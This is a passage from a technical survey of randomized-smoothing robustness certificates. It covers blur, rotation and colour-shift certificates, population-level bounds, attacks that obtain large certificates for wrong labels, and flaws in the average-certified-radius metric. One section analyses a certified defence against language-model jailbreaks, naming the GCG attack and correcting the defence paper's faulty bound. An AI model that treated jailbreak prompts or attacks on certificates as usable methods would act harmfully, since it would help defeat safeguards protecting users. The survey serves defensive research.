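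Sun and colleagues reported the average certified radius around the corrupted images instead of accuracy. A misclassified image counts as zero, so a low average can reflect more errors, smaller radii or both. Each radius covers further changes to an already foggy image, but not the fog itself. The noise level was 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Clean | High frequency | Middle frequency | Low frequency |
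|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

With ordinary noise training, low-frequency corruptions reduced the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. Networks built for empirical robustness stayed accurate on all three groups of CIFAR-10 corruptions, so the reduction was not simply due to images being too damaged to recognise.

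To check that frequency was responsible, Sun and colleagues added a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to each CIFAR-10 picture. Fine patterns left the average radius high, while coarse ones reduced it to below 0.3. Two changes of the same ℓ2 size can therefore have very different effects outside the certified ball. The training noise is the likely cause. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have very little high-frequency content, so the noise is strongest relative to the picture in the fine detail and mostly trains the network to ignore it.

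The proposed remedy, FourierMix, alters training images across the whole frequency range and rewards consistent predictions. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from the consistency reward, since ordinary noise training with a simpler consistency reward averaged 0.395 over all the corruptions, compared with 0.397 for FourierMix.

Plain accuracy shows a similar pattern for a purifier that first adds Gaussian noise. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) reports that such a purifier raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 42% to 85% but lowered accuracy on weather-corrupted images from 86% to 78%.

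A good result on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. Sun and colleagues also trained a smoothed classifier with AutoAugment, a set of learned image alterations. Its average radius was higher than that of plain noise training on the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions (0.372 compared with 0.363) but lower on a newer set (0.304 compared with 0.314). They suggest that AutoAugment's alterations overlap with the corruptions in the standard set.

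These corruptions are also random rather than chosen to fool a particular network. *GSmooth* (2022) gives this as the reason its smoothed classifiers did better on them than under adaptive attacks. Kang and colleagues compared random and optimised versions of the same weather effects. Random snow and fog barely affected the classifier, while optimised versions caused confident mistakes, and light optimised snow did more harm than heavy random snow.

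Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks without smoothing. Some were trained on ℓ2 attacks, so their results show how far ℓ2 robustness can carry over to other perturbations in practice. The best ℓ2-trained network scored 88.5 against ℓ2 attacks and averaged 50.7 against the six unseen attacks, where a network with ordinary training averaged 14.0. It was trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 9.4, several times larger than the radii that smoothing can certify on ImageNet.

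## Certificates built for transformations and text edits

A photograph rotated by ten degrees usually lies far outside any ℓ2 ball that smoothing can certify, even though a single number describes the whole change. A defender who knows what kind of change to expect can randomise that number instead of the pixels. The recipe has three steps:

1. Apply a fresh random change of the expected kind, such as a blur of random strength, to each copy of the input, and let the base classifier vote.
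2. Work out how an attack alters the distribution of these copies, and bound how far the vote can move for the worst possible base classifier.
3. Find the largest attack at which the top label still wins.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, proves a general theorem for the second step. The theorem uses the same Neyman–Pearson argument as the Gaussian certificate but applies to other smoothing distributions and other kinds of change.

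### Blur, brightness and contrast

The theorem is easiest to apply when two changes in a row are equivalent to one change of the same kind. Gaussian blur has this property because the squared radii of successive blurs add. A blur with a radius of 3 pixels followed by one with a radius of 4 equals a single blur with a radius of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

Suppose the defender blurs each copy of an image by a random squared radius, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean m. An attacker who has already blurred the image by a squared radius s adds s to every draw. Exponential draws above s have the same distribution as the full set of draws with s added to each. The copies of the attacked image therefore have the same distribution as the copies of the clean image that the defender blurred by more than s, which are a share exp(−s/m) of the total.

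If 99% of the clean copies get the top label, the worst case is that the other 1% all fall within this share. They still make up less than half of it as long as the share is above 2%. In general, the label is certain to stay the same for any s below

m × ln( 1 / (2(1 − pA)) )

For pA = 0.99 this is 3.91m, so a mean of 10 certifies blurs with a radius of up to 6.25 pixels. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, m, would give 2.33m for the same vote. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise does better when the vote is lopsided, while all the distributions they compared give similar results for close votes. The certificate covers only additional blurring, so one computed from a blurred image does not cover the sharp original.

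For brightness, the attacker adds the same number to every pixel value, and the defender adds a random Gaussian number in the same way. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a 99% vote certifies any uniform brightening or darkening up to 0.47. A change of 0.47 has an ℓ2 norm of about 180 on a 224 by 224 photograph. This definition does not clip values to the range 0 to 1, so the certificate does not cover a brightened photograph with clipped highlights.

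Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel value by a factor, which makes certification harder when the attacker may also change brightness. If the attacker reduces the contrast to 60%, the defender's brightness noise is larger relative to the altered image than to the original. Li and colleagues therefore add a step that bounds how much this mismatch could lower the vote share. At 60% contrast, a 99% vote counts as only 88%, and they compute the certified range from the lower figure.

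### Rotation and interpolation errors

Rotations do not combine as neatly as blurs. When a picture turns by 15 degrees, most of its pixels land between grid points, so the software computes each new pixel value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. This interpolation slightly changes the picture. Two turns of 15 degrees require two interpolations, so the result differs from a single turn of 30 degrees. A vote over random rotations of the attacked picture therefore uses different images from a vote over random rotations of the original, and the simple argument used for blur fails for rotation.

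TSS returns to ordinary Gaussian noise on the pixels and uses it to cover a range of angles:

1. Rotate the clean image to many evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. Smooth the classifier at each of these angles, check that the label is always the same, and record the smallest certified ℓ2 radius.
3. Compute an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest sampled angle.
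4. Certify the whole range if this distance is smaller than the smallest radius.

The third step has to cover infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues divide each gap between neighbouring angles into much finer steps and measure the distance at each step. For the angles between these steps, they prove a limit on how fast the distance can change, based on the contrast between neighbouring pixels and how far each pixel is from the centre. They black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture to avoid sudden jumps at the edges.

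The finer steps require only image processing, not votes. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 556 angles with 200 finer points per gap, so they needed 556 votes instead of roughly 111,000. The distance calculation took less than two seconds per image on average and does not depend on the classifier, so a defender can reuse it for other models. All the votes have to be valid at once, so the defender must divide α among the angles.

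The table gives results, in per cent, for 500 ImageNet photographs. The last two columns show empirical robust accuracy under adaptive attacks for the smoothed network and for an ordinary network, which scored 74.4% on clean images.

| Transformation | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
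| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For blur and brightness, the certified accuracy is within about one point of the accuracy under attack, so the certificates are nearly exact on average. The gaps are larger for rotation and resizing, where smoothing provides a proof but it is doubtful that it makes the network more robust. Under attack, the ordinary network did about as well as the smoothed one on rotated images and 13 points better on resized ones. Each of these two transformations has only one parameter, so a fine search covers most of the possible attacks, and the ordinary network's scores are probably close to its true robustness.

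TSS was still a large advance. It certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with at most 49.4% for earlier methods. Li and colleagues believe TSS was the first to give such rigorous guarantees on full-sized ImageNet.

Mikhail Pautov and colleagues instead bound the probability that a random transformation changes the label, a form of probabilistic robustness. Suppose the classifier mislabels the chow chow photograph only at rotations between 17.0 and 17.3 degrees. A random angle within ±30 degrees falls in that interval 0.5% of the time, so a 1% bound on the probability of a changed label would be correct. No valid TSS certificate could cover the full ±30 degrees for this classifier.

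### Searching for the radius by computer

Each type of noise has so far needed its own derivation. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) replaces the derivation with a numerical search that works for any continuous noise distribution and any ℓp norm. The search starts with one direction in which an attacker might change the image and increases the size of the change until the worst-case base classifier produces a tie. It repeats this for other directions and takes the smallest change that produces a tie as the radius.

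This gives a valid certificate only if the search finds the attacker's best direction; otherwise the reported radius is too large. For noise types with a known formula, the UniCR radii closely match the exact ones, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not always strictly satisfy certified robustness.

Their calculation of statistical confidence assumes that the search has succeeded, and it allows an error of 0.1 in the estimated probabilities. When one class wins nearly all the votes, an error that large can change the radius a lot. With Gaussian noise, a vote share of 0.89 gives a radius of 1.23σ, while a share of 0.99 gives 2.33σ. None of the attacks they tried succeeded at the computed radii, but certified radii are usually smaller than the distance at which attacks start to succeed, so such a test would probably miss a moderate overstatement of the radius.

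Another problem is that the largest reported gains come from tuning the noise separately for each test image. Hong and colleagues did this to make each image's radius as large as possible, which raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 38.6% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to 62.6% on ImageNet. These higher figures are not certified accuracies in the usual sense, because a separate search for each image invalidates the certificate, as Súkeník and colleagues had shown for the noise level. Hong and colleagues concede that the result might be inaccurate if someone alters the image before the tuning.

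Tuning one noise distribution for a whole dataset avoids this problem but gains much less. On MNIST, they varied the exponent β in a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x/a|^β), where β = 2 is Gaussian noise and β = 1 is Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked and often used for ℓ1. They scored each distribution by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For ℓ1, the best exponent was 0.75, which scored 2.84, compared with 2.74 for Laplace noise. For ℓ2, the best exponent was 2.25, which scored 2.21, compared with 2.20 for Gaussian noise. They conclude that Gaussian noise is not optimal for ℓ2, but a difference this small on 1,000 images is weak evidence.

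### Accuracy when the whole population shifts

All the images a classifier receives may change together, for example when a new camera has a different colour balance. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) guarantees the classifier's accuracy over the shifted population rather than the label of any one image. It measures the shift by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change per image that turns the old population into the new one while keeping the true labels.

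The classifier labels a single noisy copy of each image, with no vote. For two images a distance d apart, the distributions of noisy copies overlap except for a share that grows with d, so the chance of a correct label can differ by at most this share. With Gaussian noise, averaging over the population gives

loss of accuracy ≤ 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

where ε is the average change per image. The average works because the bound rises ever more slowly as the distance grows, so spreading the changes unevenly cannot increase the total loss beyond the bound for the average.

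With σ = 0.5 and an average ℓ2 change of 0.1, accuracy drops by at most 8 points. This bound holds even if an attacker leaves four in five images unchanged and moves the rest by 0.5 each, which an ordinary certificate with a radius of 0.4 would not cover. But the population bound weakens quickly as the average change grows. At an average of 0.5, it allows a loss of 38 points, whereas a strong vote can certify that a single image keeps its label at that distance.

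The same theorem applies to colour shifts, with distance measured in the parameters that control the colours. Kumar and colleagues model a colour shift by multiplying the red, green and blue values by separate factors, then rescaling the image so that its highest value is 1. If the classifier sees only one randomly chosen colour channel, the rescaling cancels any factor the attacker applied to it. On CIFAR-10, this gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. For hue, they rotate every colour by the same random angle on the colour wheel, so an attacker's rotation makes no difference. Noise that removes the property under attack allows a certificate for changes of any size, provided the classifier can work without that property.

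Certifying accuracy for the whole population took about 25 seconds, because it needs roughly as many noisy copies in total as an ordinary certificate does for one image. However, someone must specify the kind of shift beforehand. If no setting of the colour controls turns an old image into the new one, the distance between them is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Kumar and colleagues leave harder shifts, such as changes in the weather, to future work.

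Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, also bounds the average loss under every distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. This method needs only the model's outputs, and Weber applied it to large image and language models.

### Keeping a few tokens of a text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to tokens, since there is nothing halfway between "dog" and "lion". A defender can instead hide most of the tokens at random, have the base classifier label what remains, repeat this many times, and take a vote over the labels.

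Suppose the text has n tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces r tokens. If a copy keeps none of the replaced tokens, it is identical to the copy that the same random choice would have produced from the original text. The probability of this is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The attack can affect only the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ. In the worst case, the top label loses that share and the runner-up gains it, so the label is safe if

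pA − pB > 2(1 − ρ)

For n = 100 and k = 10, the required margin is 0.20 for one replaced token and 0.83 for five. Six replacements require 0.96, and seven would require more than 1, which no vote can reach.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this method against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model comply with harmful requests. The defence always keeps the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the operator's instructions, and samples only from the user's text. It blocks the model's access to the hidden tokens without deleting them, so the other tokens keep their positions. An ordinary model performs poorly on text with such gaps, so they fine-tune the model on texts with many tokens hidden.

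Their theorem and algorithm, however, contain the wrong condition. In both, the margin must exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), and a later result in the same paper uses the equivalent 2 − 2ρ. The printed threshold is therefore too low by 1. For n = 100, k = 10 and five replaced tokens, it is negative, so any statistically clear majority, however narrow, would receive a certificate.

The error matters at the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens. A single replaced token then appears in 70% of the copies, so a base classifier that outputs "safe" whenever that token is present would overturn even a unanimous vote. No certificate based on the votes alone can therefore cover even one edit at this setting. The next table compares the largest number of edits the correct condition allows, assuming a unanimous vote, with the median radius Cheng and colleagues report. The last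 column gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Most edits certifiable | Reported median | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2 |
| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6 |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8 |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9 |

The misprint does not explain all of this. With 70% of the tokens kept and 100,000 copies, even the printed condition allows at most seven edits, yet another table in the paper reports average radii above 14 for the same setting. The two tables also give different accuracies on ordinary questions, 94.1% and 67.9%, although the paper names MMLU as the measure for both.

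The measured results do not depend on the formula. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful tokens, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence about that attack but does not guarantee robustness.

The proof also compares the two texts position by position, so it covers only replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues count insertions and deletions among the permitted edits, but inserting a token at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one, which can change the token at every position. Many jailbreaks also change the length of the text by adding tokens to the end of a request.

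A defender can add a text purifier, such as a language model that fills in the hidden tokens of each randomised copy before classification. The language model is then part of the base classifier, so the certificate stays valid. As with image denoisers, the purifier must run on the randomised copies, not on the whole prompt beforehand.

### Combining perturbation sets

Each of these certificates applies only to the perturbation set named in its proof, so two separate certificates do not cover a combined attack. If the chow chow photograph has one certificate for rotations up to 30 degrees and another for brightness changes up to 20%, neither applies when an attacker both rotates and brightens it.

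Li and colleagues therefore wrote separate proofs for several combinations. Blur, shift, brightness and contrast together behave like a single change with several settings, so the general theorem applies. On ImageNet, certified accuracy for all four was 32.8%, even with much smaller ranges than in the separate tests, such as shifts of up to 10 pixels instead of 100. For rotation and brightness together, the proof must track how the brightness change affects the interpolation error. Certified accuracy fell from 30.4% for rotation alone to 26.8% when brightness changes of up to 20% were added.

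They also allowed a small extra change to any of the pixels, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05, to represent an attacker who performs the transformation inexactly. This lowered certified accuracy only slightly, to 26.6%. But 0.05 is very small for a photograph of this size. Saving the rotated photograph as an ordinary image file rounds its pixels to whole brightness levels, which typically changes it by about 0.4, so the saved file may already be outside the certified set.

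## Certified mistakes and inputs that were already attacked

A certified label may still be wrong, and the service that issues the certificate cannot detect whether the photograph was altered before it arrived. In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues use these two facts to argue against treating certificates as evidence of security.

### Certificates for wrong labels

A simple example is a classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.75 whatever the input. In smoothing, this could be a base classifier that ignores the image and randomly answers "chow chow" three times out of four. With σ = 0.5 and enough noisy copies, every image, including a photograph of a lion, gets a valid certificate as a chow chow with a radius of about 0.34.

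Certified accuracy would expose this classifier, but measuring it requires the true labels, which a service does not have for the images it receives.

Some of a trained classifier's wrong predictions also receive certificates. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, one in five certificates from full smoothing at radius 0.14 was for a wrong label. The share fell to 13% at radius 0.50 and about 10% at 0.75. For unaltered photographs, a larger radius is therefore some evidence that the label is correct, but an attacker who chooses the input can break this pattern.

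### Why a certificate does not reveal an attack

The argument by Cullen and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At deployment, nobody knows the true label of the incoming image.
2. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from that image to the nearest one with a different label.
3. Clean and attacked images can both be some distance from the nearest change of label, so both can receive certificates.
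4. A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has altered the image.

The third premise holds because the calculation uses only the votes around the received image. That image could be a clean chow chow photograph with an adversarial example some distance away. It could be an altered photograph labelled "lion", with the original some distance away. It could also be a mislabelled altered photograph whose nearest neighbour with a different label is mislabelled too. The same votes would give the same radius in all three cases.

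However, an attacker has to change an image more to get the wrong label certified than just to get the wrong label. An image that has just crossed the boundary between two labels has a certified radius close to zero, and *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a small radius would probably prompt an inspection. To get a larger radius, the attacker has to move the image further, until most of its noisy copies get the wrong label.

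If an original image and its altered copy are certified with different labels, the distance between them is at least the sum of their certified radii. Otherwise their certified balls would overlap, and the classifier would have to give any image in the overlap two labels. If the original has a radius of 0.40 and the copy has a radius of 1.23, they are at least 1.63 apart.

### Large certificates for attacked images

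In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) caused smoothed classifiers to give images wrong labels with sizeable certificates. They altered the images with smooth changes that were large in the ℓ2 norm but hard to notice. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for unaltered ones.

The paper states that attacked images received larger radii on average, but its ImageNet results only partly support this. At σ = 0.25 the averages were nearly equal, while at σ = 0.5 the average radius was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for unaltered ones. To save computation, the attack tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so trying more might have found larger radii.

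Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, obtained large certificates with smaller changes. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The attack moved it a distance of 4, and the altered image received a wrong label with a radius of 1.23. The tests used 1,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If this example used that noise level, every noisy copy got the same wrong label.

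A purifier did not prevent these attacks, which had success rates of 30% to 100% against DensePure at σ = 0.25, depending on how large a change was allowed. According to the paper's appendix, these rates count every image that did not keep a certificate for its original label, so they may include abstentions as well as certified mistakes. Vo and colleagues still found the denoiser-based defence the most effective of the three they tested.

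The user study does not establish the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. When participants compared images from the new attack and the 2020 attack, they chose the new attack's as more natural-looking 58% to 74% of the time. This shows only that its changes were less conspicuous than the older attack's.

None of this makes a certificate false, as both groups acknowledge. In the example above, the original is 4 away from the altered copy, well outside the altered copy's certified ball of radius 1.23. Vo and colleagues allowed changes of between 2 and 10, and even 2 is larger than any radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.25 or 0.5.

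### When an attack cannot have changed the label

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) show in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a certificate on the received image can prove that any earlier attack left the label unchanged. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the service certifies the photograph it receives as "chow chow" at radius 0.8. If someone altered the photograph, the original is at most 0.5 away, which is inside the certified ball, so it would also have been labelled "chow chow".

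This is consistent with Cullen and colleagues' argument. The service still has not determined whether the photograph was altered, but it does not need to. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a certified input as either clean or ineffectively perturbed. Mangal and colleagues conclude that a certified input "is not an adversarial example", meaning that its label matches the original's, though it may still have been tampered with. If the classifier would have mislabelled the original, it gives the received image the same wrong label.

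The reply depends on the attacker's budget, the largest change the attacker can make. With a budget of 1.0, the original of the same photograph could lie 0.2 outside the certified ball, and the certificate would not establish the original's label. The radius of 1.23 in the example from Vo and colleagues would be enough for a budget of 1.0, but that attacker moved the image by 4, which put the original outside the ball. The defender cannot tell from a received image how far an attacker has moved it, and so has to choose the budget from knowledge of likely attackers.

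Mangal and colleagues also connect certificates to correctness, but for a whole population of images. They prove that certified accuracy at radius ε on clean images is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack with budget ε. The theorem assumes that such an attack never changes an image's true label, and that clean images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. If two clean images with different labels were only 0.8 apart, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could label it correctly for both.

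### Edits that are not symmetric

The reply relies on ℓ2 distance being symmetric. If the received image is within 0.5 of the original, the original is within 0.5 of the received image. Text edits are not always symmetric. Suppose an attacker can insert up to three tokens into a prompt and turns a 20-token original into a 23-token one. A certificate for up to three insertions, computed on the received prompt, covers only versions with 23 to 26 tokens, so it does not cover the original.

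The defender therefore has to reverse the perturbation set. Zargarbashi and colleagues define the inverse ball of a received input as all inputs from which the attacker could have produced it. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens, the inverse ball contains the texts left after deleting up to three tokens, so the defender needs a deletion certificate. A 23-token prompt has at most 2,047 such shorter versions. If the attacker can only delete tokens, the defender needs an insertion certificate instead. Token replacement is symmetric, so reversing the set leaves it unchanged.

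Some image changes are asymmetric too, such as blur and changes in contrast. If an attacker can change the contrast by multiplying every pixel value by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, recovering the original requires a factor between 0.71 and 1.67, so a certificate for factors from 0.6 to 1.4 does not cover that whole range.

The attacker's edits need to be reversed only when the certificate starts from the received input. A certificate that starts from a clean test input should cover the edits as the attacker makes them, because it concerns what the attacker could turn that input into. A certified accuracy for insertions can therefore be correct on a test set even though the same certificate would not protect a service that applied it to incoming prompts.

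### What a missing certificate should trigger

Cullen and colleagues regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal that certification gives a user. A missing certificate is a reason for caution but weak evidence of an attack. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, about 30% of clean photographs had no certificate at radius 0.14. At that rate, if one incoming photograph in 1,000 were attacked and attacked photographs always failed certification, only about one uncertified photograph in 300 would be an attack.

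Mangal and colleagues suggest that a service reject uncertified inputs or flag them for human review. They also warn that a failed certification check guarantees nothing, and that attackers can deliberately cause failures to make the service less useful. Vo and colleagues measured this as a form of denial of service. In one test, where the attacker targeted a particular wrong label with a small budget, the smoothed classifier abstained on 84% of the attacked images.

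An attacker can also force a rejection even when they can't change the label. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a clean photograph has a radius of 0.8. Moving the photograph by 0.5 can reduce its radius to as little as 0.3, because the radius can shrink by up to the distance moved. The label stays the same, but the service rejects the photograph because 0.3 is below the budget. Apart from sampling error, only originals with a radius of at least 1.0, twice the budget, are sure to pass the check after an attack.

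Diffusion denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Under any attack with a budget of 0.5, a service that labels every image would therefore be correct on at least 67.8% of them. A service that rejects uncertified images can guarantee a correct answer on only 54.3%, the certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but its users know that an attack within the budget has not changed any answer it gives.

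Rejection is useful only if the service has a safe alternative, such as asking for another photograph or sending the image to a person. An attacker who can trigger many rejections may overwhelm the people checking them, so the service needs to limit each user's submissions. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues considered smoothing to require too much computation for certifying every incoming image, and preferred networks with a built-in limit on how fast their scores can change.

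### Whether to publish the radius

A published radius tells an attacker which small changes cannot work. Once an attack has succeeded, the radius around the altered image also shows how much smaller the change can safely become. The 2023 work by Cullen and colleagues used this information in an attack on smoothed classifiers and compared it with a standard gradient attack. At σ = 0.5, the results were:

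| Dataset | Attack | Success rate (%) | Median size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Using radii | 91 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard gradient attack | 92 | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Using radii | 63 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | Standard gradient attack | 82 | 2.05 | 51.46 |

The changes were about 10% smaller on CIFAR-10, which gives the fairer comparison because the success rates are nearly equal. The ImageNet medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the ImageNet difference may arise because the attack using radii failed on harder images. The time savings support the position paper's claim that a radius does not measure the effort an attack requires. The radius is still a valid lower bound on the size of the change.

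The 2023 work recommends releasing only the label. Hiding the radius alone is not enough, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate it. Even with only labels, an attacker could train a substitute model and attack that. The position paper also recommends limiting access to certificates.

Keeping certified radii secret helps only against attackers with limited access. A white-box attacker can run the certification procedure and compute every radius, so a defence that depends on hiding them fails under the usual assumption that the attacker knows the whole defence. Users only need to know whether the radius is at least as large as a stated budget, so a service can answer yes or no instead of reporting the exact value. An attacker can still use repeated queries to find where the answer changes, but this reveals less than an exact radius for every image. Publishing radii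 for a fixed test set carries less risk and lets other researchers check the results.

### The charge of "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues use the term "security theater", which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The term fits a service that displays a certificate as a sign that an image is authentic or its label correct, because a certificate shows neither. Research papers sometimes encourage this misunderstanding. Ghiasi and colleagues, for instance, introduce certified classifiers as guaranteeing that an input has not been "adversarially manipulated", although they later state the limit on the size of the change.

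This criticism does not apply when the defender states an attack budget and accepts only images with a large enough certified radius. An attacker limited to that budget then cannot change an accepted answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

The choice of budget is harder to defend. Mangal and colleagues discuss the objection that norm limits are too weak because real attackers need not respect them, and too strong because they assume an attacker can change every pixel freely. They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that nobody has formally defined all the changes that preserve an image's meaning. A second neural network could check whether two images have the same meaning, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

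This is a good reason to require robustness to small changes, but it does not show that meeting the requirement makes a system secure. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certified defences are not widely adopted and that their practical impact is unclear. A service that uses one could tell users that changes up to the stated size are very unlikely to have altered the answer, but that the answer may still be wrong.

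## Comparing certified defences

A certificate applies to one image, so comparing two defences requires a summary over a test set, usually a graph of certified accuracy against radius. The curve never rises as the radius grows, because an image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at every smaller radius.

### Reading a certified-accuracy curve

The curve of certified accuracy against radius starts at the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors. It reaches zero no later than the largest radius that the noise level σ and the number of samples N allow. For a defender who expects perturbations up to a certain size, the relevant value is the certified accuracy at that radius.

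Certified accuracy curves for different noise levels usually cross. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reruns diffusion denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with N = 10,000 and compares it with its own method, which chooses σ for each image. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. The fourth row lists the highest score in each column from the first three rows.

| Defence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
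|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Best fixed σ at each radius | 86.6 | 57.0 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| σ chosen per image, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| σ chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

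Many papers print only the fourth row, which does not describe any single deployable model. The main tables of Carlini and colleagues do this. They give their vision transformer a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 63.0% at radius 0.5, using σ = 0.25, and 32.1% at radius 1.0, using σ = 0.5. A defender who chose σ = 0.25 would certify nothing at radius 1.0, while choosing σ = 0.5 would give 32.1% there but only 53.4% at radius 0.5.

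Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, recommend this way of reporting when N and α are fixed. They assume a designer who chooses one radius and then builds the best possible model for it. Each column is a fair result for that designer, but it is a mistake to read the whole row as one curve. Carlini and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving the results for every noise level in an appendix.

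The last two rows of the table show how much harder it is for one defence to do well at all radii. With the same classifier, choosing σ for each image scored lower than the best fixed σ at every radius shown.

### The case against average certified radius

The average certified radius reduces the certified-accuracy curve to one number, which equals the area under the curve if misclassified images count as having a radius of zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this metric for randomised smoothing.

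Their theorem concerns a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the most common label. With K classes, at least one test image in K has that label. On those images every noisy copy gets the correct label, so the certified radius is the largest that N copies allow. The average certified radius is therefore at least

(σ/K) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

This grows without bound as N increases, so a useless classifier can reach any average certified radius if the defender takes enough samples.

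However, the score grows slowly with the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, σ = 1.0 and the standard 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would score 0.38. A network trained on noisy images scored 0.53 in tests by Sun and colleagues, and the constant classifier would need about 150 million copies to match it. Still, 0.38 is surprisingly good for a classifier with 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the constant classifier would score only 0.004.

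A second example shows that the ranking of two classifiers can depend on N. Suppose σ = 1, α = 0.001, and the test set has two equally common classes. One classifier always returns the same label. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version labels every image correctly.

| Sampling budget N | Constant classifier | Classifier with pA = 0.9 |
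|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead in average certified radius changes twice as N grows, although the margins at N = 100 and N = 200 are tiny. The gap at realistic budgets is more worrying, because the constant classifier reaches 1.90 with 100,000 copies, while the second classifier can never exceed 1.28, however many copies the defender uses. Certified accuracy distinguishes the two classifiers much more clearly. At N = 100, the second classifier certifies every image up to a radius of 0.756 and none beyond it, while the constant classifier certifies half of the images up to 1.50, yet the areas under these two curves are almost equal.

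This happens because the radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), grows faster as pA approaches 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ per unit of pA at 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and nearly 300σ at 0.999. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image therefore adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing because no radius is certified when pA is below 0.5.

### Gains on easy images, losses on hard ones

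Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomised smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven of those made that claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

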